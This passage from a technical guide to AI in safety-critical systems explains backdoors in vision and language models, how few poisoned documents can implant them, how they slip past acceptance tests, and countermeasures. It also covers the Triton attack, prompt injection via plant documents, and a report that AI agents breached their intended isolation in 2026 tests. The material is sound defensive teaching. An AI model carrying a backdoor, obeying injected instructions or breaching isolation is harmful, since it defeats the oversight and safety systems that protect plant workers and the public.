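A map can record where permanent signs stand. If the car stops whenever either the map or the camera indicates a stop sign, an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to defeat both. But maps can be out of date and may not include temporary signs at roadworks, where the car depends on its camera. The map also needs protection, since an attacker who can tamper with its updates could affect many junctions at once.

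Wang and colleagues found no evidence of such a combination for 12 of the 13 brands they knew to offer sign recognition, including every brand they tested. The manuals and websites mention only the camera. Maps cannot explain the attacks that failed on the rooftop either, because no map would have shown the temporary signs there.

**Other sensors** make an attack more difficult. A lidar measures shape and distance, so it might recognise the octagonal outline of a stop sign under a sticker, but it could not tell a limit of 25 from one of 45 by shape. It can also detect crossing traffic, which gives the car a chance to brake even if it has missed the sign. However, one attacker can target both the camera and a second sensor. Researchers have attacked lidar and radar with false signals or interference.

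The car also needs a rule for when the camera and the map conflict. If the camera detects a fake stop sign at a quiet junction and the map shows none, stopping delays the car by a few seconds. On a motorway, stopping for the same sign could cause a rear-end collision. Designers have to work out what each mistake would lead to on a particular road before deciding which source the car should rely on there.

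## Poisoned training data

The stickers on the stop sign worked against models that honest developers had trained on data no one had tampered with. An attacker can also alter the training data to change what a model learns, which NIST's taxonomy calls **data poisoning**. Ordinary mistakes in the data can do similar damage, and some countermeasures work against both.

### Mistakes that nobody intended

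Suppose the staff who label the 50,000 pictures for the press's camera model mistype 1 percent of the labels at random. The 500 wrong labels are scattered over all kinds of pictures, and the correct labels far outnumber them for each kind, so the model will probably still learn the right answer.

Suppose one person misunderstands the instructions and labels a hand "clear" whenever the metal sheet partly covers it. This may produce only 250 wrong labels, but they all contain the same error, so the model learns to label a partly covered hand "clear". If the same person also labelled the test pictures, the test will count this answer as correct.

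Missing cases are the other common fault. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, adding data can make the problem worse by reinforcing what the model already handles well. If 100 of the 50,000 pictures show a kneeling fitter, they make up 0.2 percent of the terms in the average loss. After the factory adds 150,000 routine pictures, those 100 make up only 0.05 percent, so errors on them influence training less.

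An attacker can poison training data to cause an error like the one with the half-covered hand, but only when the attacker chooses. To do this, the attacker adds a particular pattern, the **trigger**, to some training pictures and gives them the label the model should later output. The trained model then has a **backdoor**, which means it works normally until the trigger appears and then outputs the attacker's label.

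### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this on traffic signs in *BadNets*. In their scenario, a company that lacks the computers to train a network sends its data and network design to an outside provider. The company accepts the trained model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on pictures the company has held back. A malicious provider therefore needs a model that passes this test but misreads signs with the trigger.

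The researchers used 8,612 American images with stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. They made copies of training images, pasted a trigger about the size of a sticky note onto the signs and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limit signs. They then trained a standard network on the original and altered images, without changing its design. They did this with three triggers and compared the results with a model trained only on the original images.

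| Model | Stop signs correct | Speed limits correct | Warning signs correct | All clean images correct | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | not reported |
| Trigger: yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Trigger: picture of a bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Trigger: picture of a flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

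Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. They could choose any pattern and train the model to respond to it, so they didn't have to search for one that an existing model would misread, as Eykholt and colleagues did.

The average accuracies on clean images look harmless, but the bomb model recognised speed limit signs 12 percentage points less often than the unpoisoned model. Requiring a minimum accuracy for each type of sign might have exposed it. The flower model would have been harder to catch, since its largest drop in accuracy for any type of sign was under 4 points and its overall accuracy was slightly higher than the unpoisoned model's.

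The backdoor also partly survived retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored model on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user who downloads a ready-made model might do. The new model correctly classified 74.9 percent of ordinary signs but only 61.6 percent of those with the trigger. A model derived from one without a backdoor correctly classified 72.7 percent of ordinary signs and 70.2 percent of those with the trigger.

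### Why an acceptance test misses the trigger

Let *q* be the share of test pictures that contain the trigger, A the accuracy on pictures without it and B the accuracy on pictures with it. The test measures

accuracy = (1 − q) · A + q · B

If the trigger never occurs in the test set, *q* is 0, so B drops out of the equation and the test result is the same whether B is 90 percent or zero. More test pictures make the estimate of A more precise but provide no information about B. Even 3 million failure-free hours would not help, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears.

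A few chance appearances of the trigger would hardly change this. If one sign in 10,000 carries the trigger, a test with 10,000 pictures has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such sign. If the model is 90 percent accurate, the resulting error would be one of about a thousand.

Researchers measure B with a second test set. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) used one set of clean test images and another stamped with the trigger, a small white square. This was possible because the researchers had chosen the trigger. An assessor would have to guess it, and a greyscale patch of only three by three pixels has 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible patterns. Similar patterns may also activate the backdoor, so a search might not have to try them all. But the trigger could also be an object, such as a flower or a glove of a certain colour.

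Cruder tampering is easier to notice. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how randomly corrupting part of a language model's training text worsens its performance on clean text. The effect depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed, but an ordinary test can in principle detect it.

### How much poison is enough?

Researchers long measured poison as a share of the training data. This suggested that large models were fairly safe, since even 0.1 percent of their data is more text than most attackers could place. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption for language models.

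In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

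The backdoor was deliberately harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity was 50 higher with the trigger than for the same prompts without it. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 documents produced an increase of more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the number of documents predicted success much better than their share did.

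The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean text. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The study did test one harmful behaviour, complying with requests that the models would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, but the researchers added them while fine-tuning finished models. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning dataset to do the same, and that dataset is much smaller and usually better guarded.

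#### Follow-up work in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, issuing an attacker's command, and included the later training. They poisoned the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5 or 92.7 percent of the test prompts, depending on the type of trigger. Tests of the models' abilities on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

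With 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the rate was 1.4 percent in a single run. The effect was much weaker than in the 2025 study, which used a tenth as many documents. Making a model take harmful actions may require more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Placing poison on the public web is also less reliable than adding it to a dataset in a laboratory. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated poisoned comments on web pages and passed the pages through the usual text extraction and quality filters. Only about 4 percent of the comments remained. The researchers still consider the attack feasible, because so many pages accept comments.

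In that study, poisoned data made models favour one company over a competitor, without any trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of this effect and the larger ones less than 15 percent. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary training text includes many statements about companies that can correct a bias, but hardly ever contains a trigger. Clean training would then have little effect on a backdoor because the trigger is missing, which is also why clean tests do not find it.

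#### What this means for a camera

The figure of 250 does not carry over to vision models, which learn from different data in a different way. In *CIS-BA* (2025), attacks on an object detector became more successful as the poisoned share rose to about 0.9 percent, then levelled off. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tested models that process images and text together, image triggers that worked poorly at 1 percent became reliable at about 5 percent. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), poisoning 0.1 percent of the data failed to implant the backdoor. Tests that vary only the poisoned share of one dataset also vary the number of poisoned images, so they cannot show which of the two matters.

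The difference may not be reassuring for a safety function, because the datasets are small. The dataset for the press has 50,000 pictures, so 0.9 percent is 450. One person could relabel them in two and a half hours, at 20 seconds each.

### Data as a safety-related item

Engineers can treat training data as they already treat a safety relay, as something with a specification, a supplier, a serial number and a history. The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 and the data requirements in AMLAS mainly address whether the data suit the task, so protection against tampering requires further measures.

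The main official guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with other American agencies and international partners. It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift (ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*). Its recommendations include tracking where data come from, signing trusted revisions and using trusted computing infrastructure (CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems*, 2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

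Each measure catches some faults and misses others.

| Measure | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Data of unknown or suspect origin | Bad data from a trusted source |
| Checksum | Changes made after somebody recorded it | Faults already in the file |
| Digital signature | Files from anyone without the secret key | Bad data that the key's owner signed |
| Access control | Changes by people without permission | Changes by people with permission; faults in data from outside |
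| Label audit | Frequent wrong labels | Rare wrong labels; missing cases; poison with correct labels |
| Failure analysis of training | Faults that somebody can foresee | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Retraining from a known state | Faults that entered after that state | Faults that were already in it |
| Inspection after training | Backdoors in parts of the network that clean data leave idle | Backdoors in parts that clean data also use |

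#### Records, checksums and signatures

A provenance record for the press would show which camera took each picture and when, who labelled it, and which programs later processed it. It would not show whether the labels are correct, but if the manufacturer discovered that a labelling contractor was dishonest, staff could use it to find and remove everything that contractor supplied.

A **checksum** is a short value calculated from a file. Changing one pixel of a picture changes its checksum. Checksums are especially useful for public datasets that consist of links to pictures, because the picture behind a link can change after the curators select it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of one such dataset of 400 million entries at about $60. If the curators had published a checksum for every picture, anyone who downloaded the dataset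 could detect the replacements.

A published checksum helps only if someone compares it with the file's. Gu and colleagues found a popular model in a public collection whose file did not match its published checksum. None of the model's 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the owner had updated the file and forgotten to update the checksum. Another 22 entries in the collection had no checksum.

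An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and its checksum. A **digital signature** prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can create it, while anyone can verify it with the matching public key. It proves who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the data is of good quality, so the pictures with half-covered hands could still have a valid signature.

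Access control limits who can alter the data. The former contractor whose account nobody closed could change labels as easily as the settings of the press. The manufacturer can guard against dishonest employees by requiring a second person to approve each change and by limiting how much of the dataset any one person labels.

#### Label audits

In an audit, a second person labels a random sample again without seeing the first labels. If a fraction *w* of all labels is wrong, the probability that a sample of *n* pictures contains at least one wrong label is about

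1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

For the 250 half-covered hands, *w* is 0.005, and an audit of 500 pictures has a 92 percent probability of including at least one of them. With only 25 wrong labels, the probability falls to 22 percent.

If the staff also mistype 1 percent of labels at random, the audit will find about five of those errors and two or three mislabeled half-covered hands. An auditor who only corrects these and reports an error rate of 1.5 percent will leave the other mislabeled hands in the data. The auditor should look for what the wrong labels have in common, and then check every picture with the same feature. An auditor who has read the same ambiguous instructions as the staff may miss the mislabeled hands altogether.

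#### Failure analysis of the training process

Manufacturers have long used **process FMEA** (failure mode and effects analysis) to prevent production faults. Engineers go through a process step by step and ask how each step could fail, what the effect would be and how they would notice. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends applying it to training, with attention to the datasets, the model, the learning process and the link to the safety life cycle. An invented extract for the press might look like this:

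| Step | Possible failure | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take pictures | No pictures from the night shift | The model misses hands under artificial light | Compare the pictures with a list of required conditions |
| Label pictures | Staff mark half-covered hands as "clear" | The press closes on a hand | Have a second person label all pictures with the sheet in place |
| Separate training and test data | Nearly identical video frames end up in both | The test result is too good | Separate by day and operator |
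| Train at an outside provider | Somebody adds poisoned pictures | A trigger disables the stop | Repeat the training on the company's own computers |
| Shrink the model for the controller | The smaller model gives different answers | Earlier test results no longer apply | Test the version that goes into the press |

The analysis is useful because it shows which steps have no check, though it does not itself detect faults. It also puts accidental and deliberate faults in one list, provided someone with security experience takes part, since safety engineers may not think of a dishonest provider.

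#### Retraining and inspection

Once developers find poisoned data, they have to remove its effects from the model. The safest way is to retrain from the beginning with the data, training program and settings they archived before the poisoning. They need the provenance records to determine when the poisoning occurred. They then have to repeat the verification, as after any retraining.

Continuing to train the suspect model on clean data takes less effort but is less reliable, as the results for the Swedish signs and the agents tested by Hu and colleagues show. TR 5469 nevertheless recommends combining light retraining on protected local data with **pruning** when an outside company has trained the model. In pruning, developers feed clean pictures into the network, remove units that hardly respond and test the network again. This can remove a backdoor because such units may respond only to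 the trigger. Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in one of their sign models that became active only when the trigger was present.

Pruning is particularly risky for a safety function because a unit that stays idle on ordinary pictures may be the one that recognises a kneeling fitter rather than part of a backdoor. Developers therefore have to test the pruned model on rare hazardous situations, which requires enough pictures of them.

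Another approach looks for triggered inputs during operation. The method in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* checks for unusual patterns in how a model distributes its attention between image and text. It detected 97 percent of triggered inputs when 1 percent of the training data was poisoned. Because it only works on models that combine images and text, it is of little use for a simple hand detector.

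Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check a model's actions before they take effect. On the press, a conventional light curtain would do this, since it is not trained on the pictures. A second camera model trained on the same pictures would probably have the same backdoor.

### Security in model documentation

A manufacturer that buys a model or dataset depends on the supplier's documentation. Two common formats are Model Cards, which describe a model in nine sections, and Datasheets for Datasets, a list of questions about how a dataset was created, but neither has a section on security.

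Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding one to Model Cards. It would cover the likelihood and danger of attacks, the sources of the data and any cleaning, protective measures such as pruning, protection against theft of the model, and the results of security tests. Datasheets would gain four questions:

- Does the purpose of the dataset make attacks more likely?
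- Did anyone take measures against attacks while preparing the data?
- Is there a list of known successful attacks and malicious accesses?
- Will there be security updates?

The third question is probably the most useful for the buyer of a camera model, because the answer may show which pictures need checking. But it only helps if the supplier has noticed the attack and is willing to admit it.

Appel acknowledges that publishing details of a model's defences could also help attackers, and that the people who fill in the form may not have the information. Many suppliers do not complete the existing forms. In one study she cites, fewer than half of the models had a model card, and fewer than a fifth of those cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. She has not yet tested whether the new questions make models safer, and suggests doing so by attacking systems documented with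 and without them.

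## AI in industrial plants, where safety and security meet in one system

A light curtain can back up the press's camera model only if nobody has tampered with the curtain or its controller. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The attack involved no AI, but a plant owner who adds AI and relies on a conventional safety system to catch its mistakes faces the same risk.

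### The Triton attack

A plant of this kind has one set of controllers to run the process and another for the **safety instrumented system**, which monitors the process and shuts equipment down when a reading passes a limit. The safety system here was a Schneider Electric Triconex. According to Dark Reading, it monitored burn management and sulphur recovery, among other things, and a malfunction could have led to explosions and the release of toxic gases.

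The attackers entered the owner's IT network in May 2017. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from there into the **operational technology** (OT), the computers that control physical equipment, and then reached the safety controllers. There they installed the malware now known as Triton, which gave them complete remote control of the safety system. The attack caused two emergency shutdowns, according to SecurityWeek's report on the later US indictment. Several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware, and the plant went into its safe state. Investigators then found the malware.

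The attackers made programming mistakes, which was lucky for the plant. If their code had been better, they might have gone unnoticed until a real emergency, when the safety system would have failed to act. They came back after the August shutdown and searched a file server for information on how the company had responded.

In March 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The indictment does not name the plant, but Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that others had identified it as the Petro Rabigh refinery complex.

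The FBI calls Triton the first attack designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and deaths if a plant runs in an unsafe condition. It also warns that attackers could design a similar attack on other manufacturers' safety systems. The FBI advises owners to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and set an alarm to appear whenever a controller's key switch is in the position that allows programming.

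### Coordinating two sets of standards

IEC 61508 leaves malicious acts largely to IEC 62443. For guidance on applying both series to the same plant, IEC refers engineers to its technical report IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019). The report includes a table of terms that the two series define differently, and covers trade-offs between safety and security measures and joint handling of incidents.

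Its central concept is the **security environment**, an area in which all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher et al., 2020) describes this as a security perimeter within which engineers carry out the safety analysis. Safety engineers can then keep their usual methods without having to predict what an attacker might do.

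The drawback is that the whole safety analysis depends on the perimeter. Take the emergency shutdown from the earlier example, which fails once in 500 demands and faces a dangerous situation once in 10 years. By chance alone, it would allow one accident in 5,000 years. Now suppose that in one of every 50 dangerous situations, an attacker has caused the danger and disabled the shutdown as well. The yearly probability of an accident becomes

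0.1 × (0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 1) ≈ 0.0022

or about one accident in 455 years. One in 50 is only an assumption, but the result is eleven times worse than the safety engineers calculated, although every figure they used for the hardware was correct.

The perimeter therefore has to appear in the safety case as an assumption that someone keeps checking. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) offers a way to organise this. It treats safety and security risks as partly connected but keeps the two teams separate. Each team builds its own argument, and they exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. Zhao's reason for keeping them apart is that the two professions differ in their processes, information, language and philosophy. In a plant, one such point could be when a flaw in the firewall is published, and the security team would then tell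 the safety team which of its assumptions no longer hold.

A more direct approach is to include attackers in the hazard analysis. *Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018) describes an industrial case in which engineers did this using the machinery safety standard IEC 62061 and the industrial security standard IEC 62443. The safety organisation could not complete even the first step, defining what belongs to the system, on its own.

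### A combined analysis of a chemical reactor

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not a part has failed. This suits learned components because an AI can operate exactly as it was trained and still lead to hazards, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. Young and Leveson adapted the method to security under the name STPA-Sec. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), it focuses on controlling a system's vulnerabilities rather than avoiding individual threats.

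In an invented example, a plant feeds a liquid into a reactor, where it reacts and gives off heat. Every ten minutes, a model outputs a temperature and a feed rate that should increase the yield. A conventional control system adjusts the cooling and the feed to match these set-points. A separate safety system with its own sensors closes the feed valve at 190 °C. The liquid already in the reactor keeps reacting, which the designers have calculated adds at most 20 °C. The temperature would therefore peak at 210 °C at most, and the vessel can withstand 220 °C.

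The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, a burst vessel and lost production. They then name the system states that could lead to these losses. The main one here is a temperature above 220 °C. Inverting it gives the first constraint, that the temperature must never exceed 220 °C. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes this step as straightforward.

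Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends each command, who or what receives it, and what feedback comes back. Each controller, human or technical, has a way of making decisions and a **process model**, its internal picture of the thing it controls (*From Silos to Systems* (2024)). If this picture is wrong, the controller can give a dangerous command. The AI model's picture comes from a database of plant measurements, while the safety system's comes from sensors wired directly to it.

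For each command, the analysts then ask when giving it, failing to give it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous. They look for accidental and deliberate causes of each dangerous case.

| Dangerous command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a low temperature with a high feed rate | The training data contain no batches with the new raw material | An attacker alters the measurements in the database | Conventional software accepts only tested combinations of temperature and feed rate |
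| The model's new set-point arrives too late | The server is overloaded | An attacker floods the network | After 20 minutes without a valid proposal, the control system returns to fixed set-points |
| The safety system does not close the valve at 190 °C | The valve sticks | An attacker changes the limit in the controller | Staff test the valve regularly, and can change the limit only with a key at the cabinet |
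| The safety system closes the valve for no reason | A sensor drifts | An attacker sends false readings to stop production | Two of three directly wired sensors must agree |

The danger in the first row is the least obvious because a low temperature looks cautious. Cooler conditions slow the reaction, so unreacted liquid builds up in the vessel. If enough builds up to add 40 °C when it reacts, instead of 20 °C, and the temperature later climbs, the safety system closes the valve at 190 °C as designed, but the vessel still reaches 230 °C. No part has failed, and each set-point may have been within its permitted range.

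A single constraint, the check on combinations, covers ordinary model errors, poisoned training data and falsified measurements. However, the plant now depends on this check for safety, so the check needs its own safety integrity level. The designers could instead lower the shutdown limit to 170 °C. The temperature would then peak at 210 °C even with the extra liquid, but there would be more unnecessary shutdowns. If the designers relied on the model alone to avoid such combinations, it would no longer fit usage level C, which allows only indirect effects on safety.

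The abstract diagram used in STPA-Sec can hide a connection. It may show the model and the safety system as two boxes with no line between them, even though engineers program both from the same laptop. STPA-SafeSec, a later version by Friedberg and colleagues, therefore maps the diagram to real components. FMVEA starts from the components and adds vulnerabilities to the usual list of ways each can fail. An analyst using it might find the laptop sooner, but would be less likely to find the accumulating liquid, since no component failure causes it.

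Neither method would help if none of the analysts knew that cooling the reactor lets liquid accumulate. STPA also gives no probabilities, so the analysts still have to decide which rows of the table to spend the most money on.

### Conflicts between safety and security measures

#### Patching and certification

Security teams want to install patches as soon as possible, but a patched safety controller may need a new certificate. *Trustworthiness* (Kurdas, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2024), a white paper by companies and institutes including TÜV SÜD, Pilz and Fujitsu, describes recertification as cumbersome and costly, and adds that some controllers are decades old and no longer receive updates. In June 2018, Schneider Electric fixed the weakness that Triton had used, but almost four years later the FBI was still warning that older versions were in use.

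If a safety controller has its own small network with few connections, the owner can often wait until the next planned shutdown to patch it. If the model runs on a separate computer, engineers can update its software every week without touching the certified controller. The owner has to pay for a second network, more equipment and staff to maintain both. Until the controller is patched, anybody who brings in an infected laptop or USB stick can still exploit the flaw.

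#### Stopping and staying available

When in doubt, safety engineers usually stop the process. An attacker can exploit this by repeatedly triggering the safety function, so that the owner loses production even though the equipment is undamaged. Safety and security also react at different speeds. According to Kurdas and colleagues, safety systems often detect and respond to a problem in a small fraction of a second, while detecting an intrusion may take minutes or longer, and experts then usually discuss how a response would affect production.

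Suppose the reactor's intrusion detector gives 50 false alarms a year. If every alarm stops the plant for 8 hours, the owner loses 400 hours of production. If an alarm only disconnects the model, the plant can continue on fixed set-points. If yield is 2 percent lower during those 400 hours, the owner loses the equivalent of 8 hours of production. Disconnecting the model works only if the conventional control system can run the plant alone and the operators have practised running it that way, which takes training time and leaves part of the model's benefit unused. If an alarm concerns the safety system itself, disconnecting the model is not enough, and the plant should stop once its owner can no longer rely on that system.

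#### Diagnostics and closed interfaces

Maintenance staff want to read a safety controller's diagnostics remotely so they can spot early signs of a fault and prevent a failure, but an attacker can use the same interface. A **unidirectional gateway** resolves much of this conflict by letting data out of a network but not in. The FBI recommends one for any application that needs data from a safety system.

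If a gateway lets nothing into the plant's control network, nobody can reset a fault or correct a setting remotely, so a technician has to travel to the plant. The gateway also blocks set-points, so a model outside the network could only display advice for an operator to enter by hand. If the reactor's owner wants the set-points to arrive automatically, at least one inward path has to remain open.

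Some manufacturers want to move AI closer to the safety function instead. When a person or object trips a light barrier, a machine tool stops, and someone normally has to confirm that the zone is clear before the machine restarts. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Paving the way for self-organizing factories* presents a project with Siemens, TRUMPF and Wibu-Systems in which AI would confirm this automatically. The partners plan to show a demonstrator in 2028. Automatic confirmation would help factories that run with few people, but a wrong confirmation could restart a machine with somebody inside. The model would be part of the safety function, so its developers would have to prove that it works and could not rely on separation instead.

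### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with other American agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In this non-binding guidance, they advise owners to understand AI, consider whether they need it in a given plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

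CISA arranges possible uses by the levels of the Purdue Model, a common scheme for industrial networks.

| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Models look for early signs of faults and alert operators |
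| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents improve business processes and analyse exported data |

The agencies take their firmest position on large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. They also note that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can lead to different answers. This makes errors harder to reproduce than with the frozen camera model, which gives the same output for the same input.

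The guidance does not exclude every kind of AI from safety. The table's level 1 entry includes maintaining a safe state, which comes close to a safety function. The agencies do not explain what evidence would be needed to use a small model for this task. They acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards mostly suit IT.

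They prefer to push data out of the OT network, so that an AI system can use it without permanent access to the plant. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should also limit AI's active control of the plant when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

This last recommendation would probably protect the reactor poorly. A proposal every ten minutes adds up to more than 50,000 a year. An operator who has approved thousands of harmless proposals is likely to stop examining them, as the Tempe operator stopped watching the road. CISA warns about this kind of dependence and recommends training, but a fixed check on combinations does not become less thorough with repetition.

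The agencies also advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 200 pumps every day, detects 18 of the 20 faults that occur in a year and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other checks. That makes about 730 false alarms a year. Only about one alarm in 42 would be real, so operators could easily start ignoring the alarms.

The guidance is less thorough in its fictional example, which describes a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It would be more serious if the model missed a failure in a generator that staff had stopped inspecting because they trusted the model.

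### AI agents in plants and laboratories

An **AI agent** plans a series of steps, uses software tools to carry them out and adjusts its plan to the results. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors can accumulate over these steps and that some actions cannot be undone. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a 20-step plan has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error.

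The survey finds the same gaps in power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks. Safety guarantees fail when conditions change or someone attacks the system, there is no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness, formal verification and runtime monitoring are rare, and human oversight is inadequate. Al-Refai and colleagues want graded certification like that in aviation and the car industry. But those industries have not yet worked out such grades even for much simpler models, as the unsettled link between AI evidence and SILs shows.

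*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a deliberately modest deployment by the energy technology company GE Vernova at two gas power plants. The assistant helps staff trace how signals in the control system depend on one another. The developers first had a model reconstruct these connections from a 6,979-page PDF. This took 3.1 hours on four powerful graphics processors, and only about half of the connections the model reported were correct. The plant's control engineers then told the developers that the original design software could export the same information directly.

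The developers also tried letting a language model plan its own searches with eight predefined operations. In the final design, fixed software searches the exported data. The language model's only tasks are to help classify questions that the software cannot interpret and to explain the results. A wrong explanation could still mislead staff during an incident, but they can check it against the evidence, and the assistant, as described, does not control the plant.

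Researchers who want agents to do more tend to set a similar limit. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) concerns agents that work out how to keep a process running after a fault. Its first safety principle is that the language model never has authority to execute anything. The paper also calls for a record of each decision and an explicit boundary between IT and OT, because an attacker could hide instructions in plant documents that the model reads (**prompt injection**). Preparing the diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits that the agent needs takes the most work, and people still have to review safety-critical documents that software has extracted.

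*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) allows agents to operate laboratory instruments but advises developers not to rely on the agent to stay within physical safety limits. The instrument's firmware, its control library or the tool that passes on the agent's commands should enforce those limits. An operator must also be able to take over immediately.

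*Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) proposes using one model to guard another. A language model suggests responses to a cyberattack, and a second model, trained to predict measurements over time, simulates their effects before any are carried out in the plant. The system outperformed two older kinds of neural network on recorded data from a water treatment testbed. The paper calls the second model a "deterministic" sentinel, but a deterministic model that approves a dangerous action once will approve it every time it gets the same input. For the reactor, the model would have to predict the buildup of unreacted liquid, which it could easily miss if its training data contained no batch where this happened.

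*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) goes furthest, with agents that help construct a control system and later change it, and demonstrates this on physical equipment. This creates a problem for safety engineers because the table of dangerous commands describes only one control structure. If agents can change that structure, someone has to either repeat the analysis before each change takes effect or keep the safety system entirely outside the part that agents may alter.

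### Showing that the separation works

In tests during 2026, AI agents breached the isolation their developers had intended. A plant owner therefore has to show that a model cannot reach the safety system, and a network diagram with no connection between the two is not enough to prove this. The same applies to the scheduling assistant in the robot cell, which belongs in usage level D only if its isolation works.

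For the reactor, engineers would first list everything that the model's computer shares with the safety system, including programming laptops, user accounts, backup servers and remote maintenance. A tester working from the model's computer, with all the model's permissions and preferably more, would then try to reach the safety controller and change its limit. Testers would also send the control system forbidden combinations of temperature and feed rate, and disconnect the model in the middle of a batch. The control system should reject the combinations and carry on without the model, and the safety system should still close the valve at 190 °C.

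The owner has to repeat these tests after changes to the network and before installing a more capable model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the capabilities of the deployed model. A tester who fails to get through may have been less skilled or persistent than the next attacker or agent.

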